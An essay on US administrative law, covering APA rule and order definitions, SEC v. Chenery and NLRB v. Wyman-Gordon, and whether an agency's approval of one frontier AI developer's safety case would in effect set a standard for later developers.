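# Agency policymaking through case-by-case decisions and its use for frontier AI standards

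## Rules, orders and the approval of an AI safety case

U.S. federal agencies make general policy in two ways. An agency can issue a rule, which usually means publishing a proposal, taking written comments from anyone and explaining the final choice. Or it can decide one party's case, give its reasons and treat the decision as precedent. Since SEC v. Chenery (1947), the Supreme Court has mostly left the choice between them to the agency.

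The second way matters for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, because many researchers want developers to write safety cases, which each cover one system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. If an agency approves one developer's safety case and gives its reasons, has it set the standard for every later developer without asking the public?

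Approval of a safety case formally binds only the developer that applied, but in practice it may have much wider effects. How wide depends on the definitions of "rule" and "order" in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 and on what courts require of an agency that changes its position.

### What the statute counts as a rule and as an order

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the procedures for most federal agencies. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, divides the statute into two parts in its guide to the *Administrative Procedure Act*: sections 551 to 559 deal with what agencies must do, and sections 701 to 706 with review by the courts. The definitions sit in section 551, which the National Archives reproduces in its text of the *Administrative Procedure Act*:

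- A rule is all or part of an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy.
- An order is all or part of an agency's final disposition of a matter other than rulemaking, "but including licensing".
- Adjudication is the process by which an agency arrives at an order.
- A licence is all or part of a permit, certificate, approval, registration "or other form of permission". Licensing covers granting, denying, revoking, amending and attaching conditions to one.

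An order is any final agency decision that is not a rule, even if the agency held no hearing and the process did not resemble a trial. Congress expressly included licensing decisions in this category. So if a statute required an agency to approve safety cases before release, each approval would be a licence, the decision to grant it would be an order, and the agency's review of the file would be an adjudication. The agency would not have to invite public comment unless that same statute required it.

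The line between rules and orders is not entirely clear, because the definition of a rule also includes the "approval or prescription for the future" of rates, prices, facilities, appliances and services, among other things. A model that customers reach over the internet is arguably a service, so a challenger could argue that approving one is rulemaking. That argument looks hard to win where the agency has ruled only on one applicant's system, because the definition of a licence explicitly includes approvals.

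A legal handbook's chapter on the *Administrative Procedure Act* distinguishes rulemaking from adjudication by function. Rulemaking regulates future conduct and resembles legislation, while adjudication settles past and present rights and liabilities. Licensing is adjudication by this test, though the boundary is not always clear. Approving a safety case is hard to classify this way because it settles one developer's rights but consists almost entirely of judgements about what people will later be able to do with the system.

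### Who takes part, and whom the result binds

Section 553 sets out notice and comment. In the text that Justia's *2023 U.S. Code* (2023) carries, the steps are these:

1. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice gives the time, place and nature of the proceedings, the legal authority for the rule, and either its proposed terms or a description of the subjects and issues. Since a 2023 amendment it must also give the web address of a plain-language summary of no more than 100 words.
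2. Interested persons send in written data, views or arguments. The agency decides whether to hear them in person as well.
3. The agency considers what it received and issues the rule with a concise general statement of its basis and purpose. The Supreme Court confirmed in Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association (2015) that the agency must also respond to significant comments.
4. The agency publishes a substantive rule at least 30 days before it takes effect.

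Any interested person may later petition the agency to amend or repeal the rule. Section 553 does not cover military or foreign affairs functions, or matters relating to public property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts. An agency can also skip notice and comment for interpretative rules and general statements of policy, or when it finds good cause to think the procedure impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

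Far fewer people take part in an adjudication than in a rulemaking. Under section 551, a party is someone whom the agency has named or admitted, or who has a right to be admitted and properly asks. For a safety case, that probably means only the developer. Rival companies, users and outside critics can take part only if a statute or the agency's regulations allow it, or if the agency invites them.

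The Act also requires little written explanation. Where no statute calls for a hearing on the record, section 555(e) requires the agency to give an applicant prompt notice of a denial, normally with a brief statement of the grounds. It sets no such requirement for approvals. An agency that explains at length why it approved a safety case may therefore be doing more than the Act requires, but a one-paragraph approval would give later applicants little to rely on.

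The two procedures also differ in whom they bind. A valid substantive rule binds everyone it describes, including companies that did not exist when the agency wrote it. An order binds only the parties to it, so a second developer breaks no law by falling short of what the agency accepted from the first. The first approval affects the second developer only when that developer applies for its own approval and the agency compares its application with the first approval.

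### How one approval comes to govern the next

The comparison has legal force because Section 706 requires courts to set aside agency action that is arbitrary or capricious. In practice, a court checks whether the agency's reasons connect the facts to its decision. If an agency treats two similar applicants differently without explaining why, its decision is easy to challenge.

The Supreme Court said in INS v. Yang (1996) that if an agency announces and follows a general policy, whether "by rule or by settled course of adjudication", an irrational departure from it can be arbitrary. Under FCC v. Fox Television Stations (2009), an agency can still change its policy if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons. It does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one, but it owes a fuller explanation when it contradicts its earlier factual findings or upsets serious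 reliance on the old policy.

Suppose an agency approves Developer A's safety case and writes that attempts by two independent teams to break the model's safeguards were sufficient evidence. Developer B then submits the same kind of evidence for a similar model. The agency may still refuse B, but it must either say how B's model differs or acknowledge that it no longer thinks two teams are enough and explain why. If it does neither, B can cite A's approval to challenge the refusal in court.

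Developer C has used only one team. A's approval is much weaker authority against C, because it shows that two teams were enough but doesn't settle whether one would be. Two teams becomes the minimum only if the agency wrote that two were necessary or goes on to refuse everyone who has fewer. Even then, C can contest the minimum in its own case. Members of the public who think two teams are too few have had no guaranteed chance to be heard at any stage.

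A single approval may not carry this much weight. One decision is hardly a "settled course". Staff might well handle the first safety cases, and the federal appeals court in Washington held in Comcast v. FCC (2008) that an agency is not bound by staff actions it has not endorsed. But the first approved safety case would be the only example of a successful one, so a developer about to spend months on its own would study and copy it, whether or not a court ever called the decision precedent.

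### What a safety case contains

For example, an agency might approve a safety case in which a developer claims that its model, when customers use it through the company's own website, will not give an untrained person meaningful help in making a biological weapon. This claim covers only one danger and one setting.

The developer might argue that the model refuses such requests, that a separate filter catches most of what the model fails to refuse, and that the developer bans users who keep trying. As evidence, it would offer test results showing how often specialists got past the refusals in a fixed number of hours, how many of those attempts the filter missed, and how quickly the developer closed the accounts. The argument also rests on the assumption that nobody steals the model and runs it without the filter, which needs its own evidence.

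An agency that accepts this safety case allows one model to go on sale, but it also makes three judgements that could carry over to the next applicant: that "meaningful help to an untrained person" is the right danger to measure, that a filter can make up for imperfect refusals, and that some number of hours of testing is sufficient. The measured failure rates would not carry over, since they describe only this model.

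The idea of a safety case came to AI from older industries. Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, point to its use in aviation and nuclear power and suggest a role for it in both government regulation and companies' own governance. They use "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide what risk is acceptable. They also stress that deployment comes in many types and degrees. A case that supports offering access to a model over the internet may not support publishing its weights (the numbers that make it work, which anyone could then copy and alter).

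Earlier the same year, Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen had sorted the possible arguments into four kinds in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*. A developer can argue that its system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that the system is trustworthy although it is capable, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The biological weapons example relies on a control argument. An agency that accepted such an argument would give later applicants very little guidance on how it would judge a trustworthiness argument.

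No standard method for frontier AI safety cases has emerged yet. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still call the debate over them "nascent". A first approval would therefore probably matter more than it would in an established field, because an AI regulator would have to choose a method rather than rely on accepted practice.

Companies have begun to apply the safety case format to their own work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines published in September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for actions that score well.) The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear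 power will be difficult, because each new level of capability adds complexity. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. An approval scheme would most likely apply to the decision to deploy.

OpenAI reviews its safety cases internally. According to Bu's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team writes a dissent looking for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced, with a safety review before a model moves to its next stage.

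None of this is a rule or an order under the Act, because OpenAI is not an agency, and its decisions don't bind other developers. Those decisions could still matter later, because the first company to submit a safety case to a regulator would presumably have already been writing them for its own managers, in a form that suited it.

### Whether any US law requires approval

As of early December 2026, no US law in force appears to require developers to get an agency's approval before releasing a frontier model. This is an inference from how lawyers and reporters describe the field, but a fairly safe one, because any survey of AI law would put such a requirement first.

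Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (18 November 2026) lists the federal measures on frontier safety as bills and frameworks that their sponsors hope to advance. Two weeks later, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that a business group was calling for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of dangerous models. A Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models, described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), was still under negotiation in September.

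The states have gone further than Congress, though apparently none requires a regulator's approval. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) names California, New York and Illinois as having frontier safety laws. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, but they don't have to wait for a regulator to accept the framework they publish. In response, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, which explains how its practices line up with the law.

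OpenAI has asked Congress for binding rules but opposes requiring an agency's approval to deploy a model. Lehane (2026), writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, discussed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, the job of evaluating the most capable models and recommending fixes, but "not to approve or block deployments".

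Mowshowitz also quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who welcomed that limit. Ball worried that the Trump administration had classified its own testing process, and that secret testing could become a de facto licensing system. The Act defines a licence to include any "other form of permission", so if developers came to need the testers' clearance before releasing a model, a court could treat the clearance as a licence and the decision to give it as an order, whatever the government called it.

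## SEC v. Chenery and the standard applied to the first company it met

The leading authority for making policy case by case is SEC v. Chenery, a dispute over shares in a utility company. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, had denied a group of managers the gain on shares they bought in their own company, although no rule forbade the purchases and the SEC found no fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the SEC's order in 1943 (Chenery I), but in 1947 it upheld a second order that also denied the managers the gain (Chenery II).

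### What the managers did

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 gave the SEC power over companies that owned gas, electric and water utilities through subsidiaries. Such a company could submit its own plan for simplifying its structure, and the SEC could approve the plan only if it was "fair and equitable to the persons affected". The SEC could also block a company from issuing new shares on terms "detrimental to the public interest or the interest of investors or consumers".

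Federal Water Service Corporation filed its first reorganisation plan in November 1937. Its managers, among them Christopher Chenery, controlled it through one class of common stock. The SEC would not accept a plan that gave this class a stake in the new company. Under the fourth plan, filed in March 1940, the managers' class would get nothing, and the preferred stock (shares with first claim on dividends) would become nearly all the common stock of the new company.

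While these plans were before the SEC, the managers bought 12,407 of the 159,269 outstanding shares of preferred stock (*SEC v. Chenery Corp.*, 1943). They bought on the open market through brokers, at prices below the book value of the stock they expected to receive, and said frankly that they wanted to protect their interest in the company. *Against the Chenery II "Doctrine"* (Lawson and Postell, 2023) adds that Chenery reported all his purchases to the SEC, and that another buyer's purchases of preferred stock had threatened his control.

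How much the managers stood to gain depends on how their stock is valued. Justice Hugo Black, who sided with the SEC, compared the roughly $328,000 they had paid with a book value of $1.16 million after the reorganisation. Groner (1946), in *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*, the second of two appeals court opinions in the managers' favour, used the SEC's own estimate of market value. By that estimate, they would have received about $395,000 of stock for $323,000, a gain Groner thought little more than the interest they had lost while waiting. The purchases would also have given them 7.4% of the votes in the new company.

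The SEC conceded that "honesty, full disclosure, and purchase at a fair price" characterized the transactions. But it held that the managers were fiduciaries, who must put others' interests before their own, and so could not trade in the company's shares while its plans were pending. In September 1941 it approved the plan on condition that the managers surrender the shares they had bought during that time for what they had paid plus 4% interest. About 6,000 other preferred shareholders could convert their shares into new stock.

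### An order stands or falls on the agency's own reasons

The appeals court set the order aside, and the SEC took the case to the Supreme Court, where it lost by four votes to three. The SEC had said it was merely applying principles of fairness that courts already recognised. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who wrote the opinion, found no such principle in the cases it cited. Courts did not stop managers from buying their company's stock just because they were managers.

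The SEC's lawyers made a better argument in the Supreme Court. They wrote that managers largely control the timing of a reorganisation, and that the SEC knew from long experience how much that mattered. Frankfurter agreed that the Act gave the SEC broad powers to deal with such abuses. But the SEC had not relied on its experience when it made the order, and the Court would judge the order only on the grounds the SEC had given at the time.

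An appeals court usually affirms a trial judge who reaches the right result for the wrong legal reason, because sending the case back would waste time. Courts treat agencies differently because an agency's order may rest on a policy judgement that Congress left to the agency, and a court that supplied a missing judgement would be doing the agency's job.

This part of Chenery is uncontroversial, and it would constrain an AI regulator. If an agency refused a safety case because the developer had tested its filter too little, the agency's lawyers could not defend the refusal in court by arguing that the developer's security was also poor.

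Frankfurter also wrote, in a remark that caused more trouble, that the problem "would be very different" if the SEC had issued a general rule and applied it to Federal Water. An agency could deny lawful transactions their usual consequences only if a court, legislature or authorised agency had already prescribed a standard of conduct that covered them. He did not say whether the SEC had to set such a standard by rule.

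The vagueness was deliberate. In a letter to Chief Justice Harlan Stone nine days before the decision, Frankfurter (1943) agreed that a general rule would have created "a totally different situation" but thought it wiser to say so "by innuendo". He worried that the SEC would take a plainer statement as a hint to issue such a rule.

Black dissented, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Frank Murphy. He saw nothing wrong with proceeding case by case, partly because "the rule of the single case is obviously a general advertisement to the trade", so other managers would read the decision and stop buying. Black also complained that the Court was sending the case back only so that the SEC could reword its opinion, and the SEC went on to do more or less that.

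### The same result for different reasons

The managers now asked the SEC to treat their shares the same as everyone else's, and in February 1945 it refused. It had no new evidence, but this time it relied on the Act and its own experience of reorganisations.

The SEC explained that managers write the reorganisation plan, can amend it at any time, and have special opportunities to learn early what the SEC thinks of it. They also control dividends and accounting, which affect the share price. Managers who are buying stock therefore have a motive and the means to encourage the public to sell cheaply. The SEC did not accuse these managers of doing so. It considered their good faith irrelevant because the absence of unfairness in such cases would be "practically impossible to establish by proof".

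The SEC expressly declined to adopt a general ban, although that reasoning sounds like one. In a note to its opinion, it pointed out that limiting managers to what they had paid would make no sense if they had paid more than the shares turned out to be worth. Small purchases unconnected with the reorganisation might need no special treatment.

The managers won again in the appeals court. Groner thought the SEC was applying to one company a standard it had never published and, by its own account, could not fairly apply to everyone, which the Supreme Court had told it not to do.

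### The reasoning of 1947

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 1947. Murphy, who had dissented in 1943, wrote the opinion. He began by explaining that the earlier decision had rejected only the SEC's reasons and left the result open. The SEC's earlier mistake gave the managers no right to the profit.

Murphy then turned to the SEC's duty to grant or refuse the request before it. If the SEC thought the managers' proposal unfair, it could not approve it merely because no rule covered the point. The managers wanted the SEC to let their purchases stand and write a rule for future reorganisations. Murphy replied that forcing this on the agency would "stultify the administrative process".

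None of this meant that rules and orders were equally good. An agency, unlike a court, can make new law for the future by issuing rules, so it has "less reason to rely upon ad hoc adjudication" to create new standards. It should fill the gaps in a statute through rules "as much as possible". But Murphy refused to make this a rigid requirement, and gave three reasons:

- A case may raise a problem that the agency could not reasonably have foreseen and has to solve anyway.
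- The agency may have too little experience of a problem to turn a tentative judgement into a firm rule.
- The problem may be so specialised and varied that no general rule could capture it.

In those situations, he wrote, the agency must be able to proceed case by case, and the choice between a rule and an individual decision "lies primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency".

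Some of these reasons fit the SEC's own conduct better than others. The SEC could plausibly say that in 1937 it had not foreseen the problem. By 1945 it had been arguing about these purchases for years, so its best remaining reason for not having a rule was that the cases varied too much. Murphy did not ask why the SEC had not at least proposed a rule in the meantime.

An agency deciding its first frontier AI safety case could cite all three of the Court's reasons for proceeding case by case. New models have abilities that nobody predicted, regulators have approved few, if any, such systems, and a safety case for a chatbot may look nothing like one for a system that runs a laboratory. The second reason would weaken with experience, because an agency that had decided twenty safety cases would struggle to argue that it still knew too little to propose a rule.

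Murphy next dealt with retroactive effect, since the managers had finished buying before the SEC announced any standard. He pointed out that every case that raises a new question has some retroactive effect, whether a court or an agency decides it. The Court should weigh the harm from that effect against the harm of a result "contrary to a statutory design or to legal and equitable principles". If the second harm is greater, the agency may apply the new standard to the party in front of it.

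He did very little weighing. He set the profits and control that the managers had hoped to secure against the dangers of such purchases, which he said "may well" be greater. He did not ask whether the managers could have known that the SEC would object. Courts in later decisions, including NLRB v. Bell Aerospace (1974), gave more weight to whether a party had relied on the old law. The facts in Chenery made the weighing easier, because the managers were due their money back with interest and would lose only the gain.

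A developer denied approval would usually have an even weaker complaint about retroactive effect. It would have lost months of work and perhaps its place in the market, but it would not yet have released the model. A company already selling its model when the agency announced a new standard would be closer to Chenery's position.

### The experience the SEC did not have

The Court decided the case five to two. Black, Reed and Justice Wiley Rutledge joined Murphy's opinion, so four justices supported its reasoning. Justice Harold Burton agreed with the result but gave no reasons. Frankfurter and Justice Robert Jackson dissented. Chief Justice Fred Vinson and Justice William Douglas, who had chaired the SEC during the dispute, took no part.

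Jackson's dissent, filed that October, contains the best-known criticism of the case. He counted five places where the majority deferred to the SEC's experience, though the majority had also said that the SEC had never before faced the problem of managers trading during a reorganisation. On the majority's reasoning, he wrote, the SEC had won because of its "accumulated experience" in solving a problem that was new to it.

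The line is a good one, but the majority can answer that the SEC had handled many reorganisations and knew what managers could do during one, even if it had not ruled on this kind of share purchase. People often use general experience to judge a new problem. This answer gets weaker as the new problem becomes less like the old ones. A regulator whose experience is of ordinary software would have a poor claim to deference on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

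Jackson's more serious objection, which gets less attention, was that even if an agency may announce a general standard in one party's case, the SEC had refused to announce one. He argued that it had kept the power to take the gain from some managers and leave it with others, and that nobody could predict which it would do. He called this "power to decide without law". He had made the same point in a December 1946 letter to Black, which Lawson and Postell quote, writing that the SEC had decided the case without reference to anything that would govern it "in the same case tomorrow".

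Later events gave this objection some support. Chenery's group went back to court in 1951 and lost again. The appeals court's opinion records that the SEC had since rejected the rule it used against them and had never applied it in a later reorganisation. Lawson and Postell present this as the group's claim but treat it as true. If it is, the SEC's decision in the leading case on making policy case by case never became its general policy. Black's advertisement to the trade would then have been misleading, because any managers who gave up buying stock in response would have been following a standard that the SEC did not go on to enforce.

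### Whether lawyers read too much into the case

Chenery II is conventionally read as letting an agency make policy by rule or by decision whenever its statute allows both. Lawson and Postell call this a serious overreading. They point out that only four justices signed the opinion, that it prefers rules where possible, and that it leaves the choice "primarily", not exclusively, to the agency. They also stress that the SEC's second order rested on the Act's own words. On their narrower reading, an agency with no rule to apply must justify its order as an application of the statute, and a court can check whether the agency has read the statute correctly.

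The text partly supports this. Murphy did prefer rules, and his statement that agencies must be free to act case by case refers to the three situations he had just described. A court could accurately quote him to hold an agency to those situations. But he gave courts no test for deciding when an agency should have used a rule, so his preference reads more like advice than law.

The number of signatures is a weak argument against the second Chenery opinion, because four of the seven participating justices signed each one. Frankfurter saw this problem at once, and Lawson and Postell quote his letter warning Jackson that the first opinion "was also by a Court of four". Yet they do not question the principle from that 1943 opinion, that an agency's order must be judged on the grounds the agency gave for it, though it also had only four signatures.

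The opinion is hard to reconcile with Lawson and Postell's claim that the SEC was only applying existing law. Murphy wrote that the SEC could use the case for "announcing and applying a new standard of conduct", and he described the Court's task as reviewing an order in which an agency announces a new principle. Lawson and Postell also say everyone understood that the SEC was creating a new norm "out of thin air". If the order created new law, it is difficult to read the opinion approving it as forbidding agencies to do so.

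Their constitutional argument does not depend on what Murphy meant. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An agency has executive power, which is power to carry out existing law. Any power it has to make law must come from Congress.
2. Congress can hand over only power that it has itself.
3. When Congress takes away people's liberty or property, it must do so through general laws that look forward. The Constitution forbids it to single out individuals for punishment or to punish past conduct that was lawful at the time. With narrow exceptions such as impeachment, it cannot decide one person's case.
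4. So Congress cannot authorise an agency to invent a standard while deciding one person's case and take that person's property under it. If the agency may make law at all, it must do so through general rules for the future.

Their argument covers only decisions that deprive someone of life, liberty or property, and they accept that most agency adjudications, which concern claims for benefits, are constitutional. They admit that the argument is not "deductively airtight", since agencies do not follow Congress's lawmaking procedure whether they issue rules or decide cases. They think a litigant who made it directly in court today would be "quixotic at best". They want judges to use it as a reason to presume that a statute does not let an agency make law by deciding cases.

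A defender of the conventional reading can reply that Congress had already passed a general law governing future conduct. Since 1935 the Act had required every holding company's plan to be fair and equitable, and it let the SEC act through "rules and regulations or order". Lawson and Postell agree that the Act gave the SEC both powers. Somebody had to decide what "fair" meant the first time a manager bought stock during a reorganisation, and courts often interpret vague laws in the same way.

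They answer that nobody could have worked out from the word "fair" that honest purchases on the open market would cost the buyers their gain. They say courts fill small gaps in existing law, whereas the SEC made up a new duty. That is a fair criticism of what happened to Chenery, but it mainly concerns surprise. A stricter test for retroactive effect would address most of it without stopping agencies from setting standards in individual cases.

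The conventional reading also describes current law better. The Supreme Court reaffirmed it in Bell Aerospace, though the Court left room for judges to find an abuse of discretion. The Sixth Circuit narrowed it in Brown-Forman (2026), a dispute over a standard that the Labor Board did not need in order to decide the case before it.

The Court has moved towards one of the checks that Lawson and Postell wanted. In Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. This may change less than it seems to, because Congress can still give an agency discretion by using broad words. "Fair and equitable" seems to be an example, and "safe enough" in an AI statute would probably be another.

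Of the current practices Lawson and Postell criticise, pharmacy registration is the closest to an AI approval scheme. The Drug Enforcement Administration can revoke a pharmacy's registration for filling prescriptions despite "red flags" that suggest abuse. It develops the red flags through individual orders and has never published a list. A research centre that Lawson and Postell cite reports that this makes pharmacies reluctant to fill prescriptions for drugs that treat opioid addiction. AI developers might become just as cautious if they had to infer a safety standard from decisions about other companies' models.

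Their constitutional argument would probably not stop an agency from approving a first safety case, since an approval takes nothing from the developer. The argument applies more plausibly to a refusal, because the developer owns the model and wants to sell it. For orders that contain a new general standard, they favour a proposal by the law professor Matthew Stephenson. Under it, the agency would admit that its order made a rule and, if it skipped public comment, explain why waiting for comments would have harmed the public interest. They would also add stronger protection against retroactive effect to his proposal.

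## NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon and the standard announced only for later cases

The managers in *Chenery* lost their gain under a standard that the SEC announced after they had bought the shares. An agency can avoid this retroactive effect by deciding the current case under the old standard and applying the new one only to later parties. The National Labor Relations Board (the Labor Board), which runs the elections in which workers decide whether to unionize, did this in 1966. When the U.S. Supreme Court considered the new standard in *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon Co.* (1969), six of the nine justices thought the Board had made it unlawfully, but the Board still won by seven votes to two.

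### The voter lists

The NLRB's *Excelsior Underwear Inc* (1966) arose from two elections that unions had lost. Workers at Excelsior's plants in South Carolina voted 206 to 35 against a union in December 1963, and drilling crews at a firm called Kellogg voted 21 to 9 against one the following May. Both employers had sent their workers letters during the campaign but refused to give the union the names and addresses it needed to do the same. The unions asked the Board to set the results aside.

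Until then, the Board had declined to make employers share employees' addresses. In April 1965 it combined the two cases and asked the parties whether an election could be fair if the union lacked the address list, and whether only employers who had mailed anti-union material should have to provide one. It also asked whether a mailing service could send the union's letters so that the union never received the addresses.

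The answers would affect every later election, so the Board also invited "certain interested parties" to file briefs and join the oral argument. Six labour organisations accepted, as did two national employers' groups, the Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers. The Board published no general notice, so other employers and the workers whose addresses were at stake could comment only through these organisations.

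Solicitor General Erwin Griswold, arguing for the government, defended the Board's choice of which groups to invite. In the transcript of the Supreme Court argument in *National Labor Relations Board v. Wyman-Gordon Company* (1969), a justice asks whether the Board had invited "a somewhat exclusive group". Griswold said yes, "but a rather representative group". The employers' lawyer, Quentin Young, thought the choice was unfairly weighted against employers. Only two of the eight groups represented employers, but that proves little, because the groups were not voting and those two spoke for a great many companies.

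The law professor Cornelius Peck, quoted in Leahy's *Rule-Making and Adjudication in Administrative Policy Making* (1969), raised a better objection. He doubted that briefs from invited groups could replace comments on a proposed rule. People writing briefs address the facts of one dispute and may feel confined to the evidence that the parties have put in, while people commenting on a draft rule can point out defects in its details.

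In February 1966, the Board ruled that an employer had to send the Board's regional director the names and addresses of all eligible voters within seven days after an election was approved or ordered. The director would then give the list to all parties. If the employer did not send the list, the Board would set the election aside whenever a party properly objected.

The standard applied only to elections ordered or agreed to more than 30 days after the decision. The Board did not apply it to Excelsior or Kellogg because it thought penalising employers who had relied on its earlier decisions would be unfair. The delay matched the Administrative Procedure Act's 30-day wait for substantive rules, which made the decision look even more like a rule.

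### Why Excelsior did not appeal

A doubtful new standard usually reaches a court because the party that lost under it appeals. Excelsior had no reason to appeal because the Board let its election result stand. An AI developer that won approval would have no reason to appeal either.

Labour law made an appeal even harder. Courts generally do not review the Board's election orders directly. An employer that loses an election normally gets to court by refusing to bargain with the union, waiting for the Board to rule that the refusal is an unfair labour practice, and then contesting the election when it challenges that ruling. Excelsior could not take this route because it had no union to bargain with.

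A justice told Griswold that the Board had prevented judicial review, "deliberately or otherwise", by writing an opinion in favour of the unions and a decision in favour of the employer. Griswold conceded that Excelsior itself could not be reviewed but saw no problem, since a later employer could contest the requirement in its own case. The unions that lost the two elections also had little reason to complain, because they had obtained the list they wanted for future campaigns and could presumably try again.

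The later employer was Wyman-Gordon, which had about 1,750 production and maintenance workers at three Massachusetts plants. The Boilermakers' union petitioned for an election there in July 1966, and the Steelworkers joined the contest. In September the regional director ordered the election and told the company to file the list. The company offered the names but not the addresses, according to Aldrich (1968) in *Wyman-Gordon Company et al., Appellants, v. National Labor Relations Board, Appellee*, the opinion of the First Circuit, the region's federal appeals court.

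The vote went ahead without the list. The Steelworkers received 555 votes and the Boilermakers 226, while 903 workers voted against both. Both unions objected, and the regional director set the result aside and ordered another election. When the company again refused to hand over the list, he issued a subpoena for it. The Board then sued in federal trial court, where Garrity (1967), in *N. L. R. B. v. Wyman-Gordon Company*, ordered the company to comply.

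Young told the Supreme Court that refusing was the only way his client could test the requirement. By refusing, the company lost the result of an election it had won by more than 100 votes. The Supreme Court did not rule until more than three years after Excelsior, and the Board held 8,116 elections in the 1967 fiscal year alone. Young agreed that the Board had applied the requirement uniformly throughout, apart from small exceptions such as misspelt names and quick elections in the construction industry.

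### The First Circuit's objection

The First Circuit reversed the trial court in 1968. Chief Judge Bailey Aldrich accepted that agencies may make policy by deciding cases, as the SEC had in Chenery. But in Excelsior the Board had decided the case for the employers and then announced the opposite principle for everyone else. Aldrich wrote that the Board had "designed its own rulemaking procedure" and followed only the parts of the Act it chose.

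Aldrich saw "little or no objection" to voter lists, but said it would be neither honest nor wise for the court to overlook the procedure because it approved of the policy.

Judge Frank Coffin dissented on a ground that the Board had not argued. The Act lets an agency skip notice and comment for rules about its own procedure, and he thought the duty to supply a list before an election was such a rule, much like the duty to post notices of the vote. Aldrich replied that the duty was meant to help unions campaign, not to help the Board count votes, because the Board had waived it when too little time was left for the union to use the list. His reply persuaded at least five members of the Supreme Court.

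The Board's method was not obviously unlawful, however. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, four other federal appeals courts had expressly upheld it.

### How the justices voted

Justice Abe Fortas announced the result in April 1969 in an opinion that Chief Justice Earl Warren and Justices Potter Stewart and Byron White joined. It was a plurality opinion, meaning that it had the most support among the justices who agreed with the result, but not a majority of the Court.

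Fortas agreed with Aldrich about Excelsior. The Board's statute requires it to make rules as the Administrative Procedure Act prescribes, but it had published nothing in the Federal Register, had notified only selected organisations and had not let all interested parties take part. Agencies may develop policy in decided cases, he wrote, but those policies are "applied and announced therein". The Board had not applied the list requirement to the only companies it had power over in Excelsior.

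He then upheld the order against Wyman-Gordon. In the company's own election case, the regional director had told it to file a list. The Board had the power to give that instruction, and the company had to obey it whether or not Excelsior was valid.

A similar theory had come up at the argument. Justices asked several times whether the Board could have demanded the list even if Excelsior had never existed. Griswold knew of no reason why it could not have. Young admitted that it possibly could have, but pointed out that the order rested "solely upon Excelsior".

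Justice Hugo Black, joined by Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, also voted to uphold the order, because he thought Excelsior was a proper adjudication. Justices William Douglas and John Harlan dissented. They thought Excelsior was unlawful rulemaking and the order against Wyman-Gordon was therefore invalid.

| Justices | Was the Board's method in Excelsior lawful? | If it was unlawful, does the order fall? | Must Wyman-Gordon hand over the list? |
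|---|---|---|---|
| Fortas, Warren, Stewart, White | No | No | Yes |
| Black, Brennan, Marshall | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Douglas, Harlan | No | Yes | No |
| **Total** | **6 to 3 unlawful** | **5 to 4 it falls** | **7 to 2 yes** |

The middle column explains the odd result. Six justices thought the method unlawful, and five thought that an unlawful method should defeat the order. If the Court had voted on each step separately, Wyman-Gordon would have won. But judges vote on the outcome of the case, and only Douglas and Harlan held both views the company needed.

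The seven justices who upheld the order also agreed that the Board could lawfully require such lists and could obtain this one by subpoena. Six justices faulted the Board's method, but the case is weaker authority on that point than the number suggests, because two of the six dissented and courts do not usually count dissents towards a binding holding. Lawyers have often cited the plurality as if it spoke for the Court. The Administrative Conference did so in a note to its *Facilitating the Use of Rulemaking by the NLRB* (1991), reading the case to mean that the Board cannot use adjudication to avoid the Act's rulemaking requirements when it purports to make a general rule.

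### Black's charge against the plurality

Black thought the plurality's position was worse than either of the consistent positions. He wrote that its reasoning would make courts enforce a requirement announced in a purported adjudication, even if the agency did not need that requirement to decide the case. Courts would also have to enforce rules that the agency made in violation of the Act. Fortas apparently meant to rebuke the Board, but Black said the effect was to "free the Board from all judicial control whatsoever" over its compliance with procedure.

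Fortas's opinion contains a reply to Black, though it does not name him. Excelsior by itself compelled nobody. Until the regional director directly instructed Wyman-Gordon, the company "was under no compulsion to furnish the list". An agency that skips notice and comment therefore gets something weaker than a rule, because it has told people what it will probably do but must still issue an order to each of them.

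The plurality did reject Griswold's claim, made at argument for the Board, that all employers were legally obligated to follow Excelsior, even without an order in their own case.

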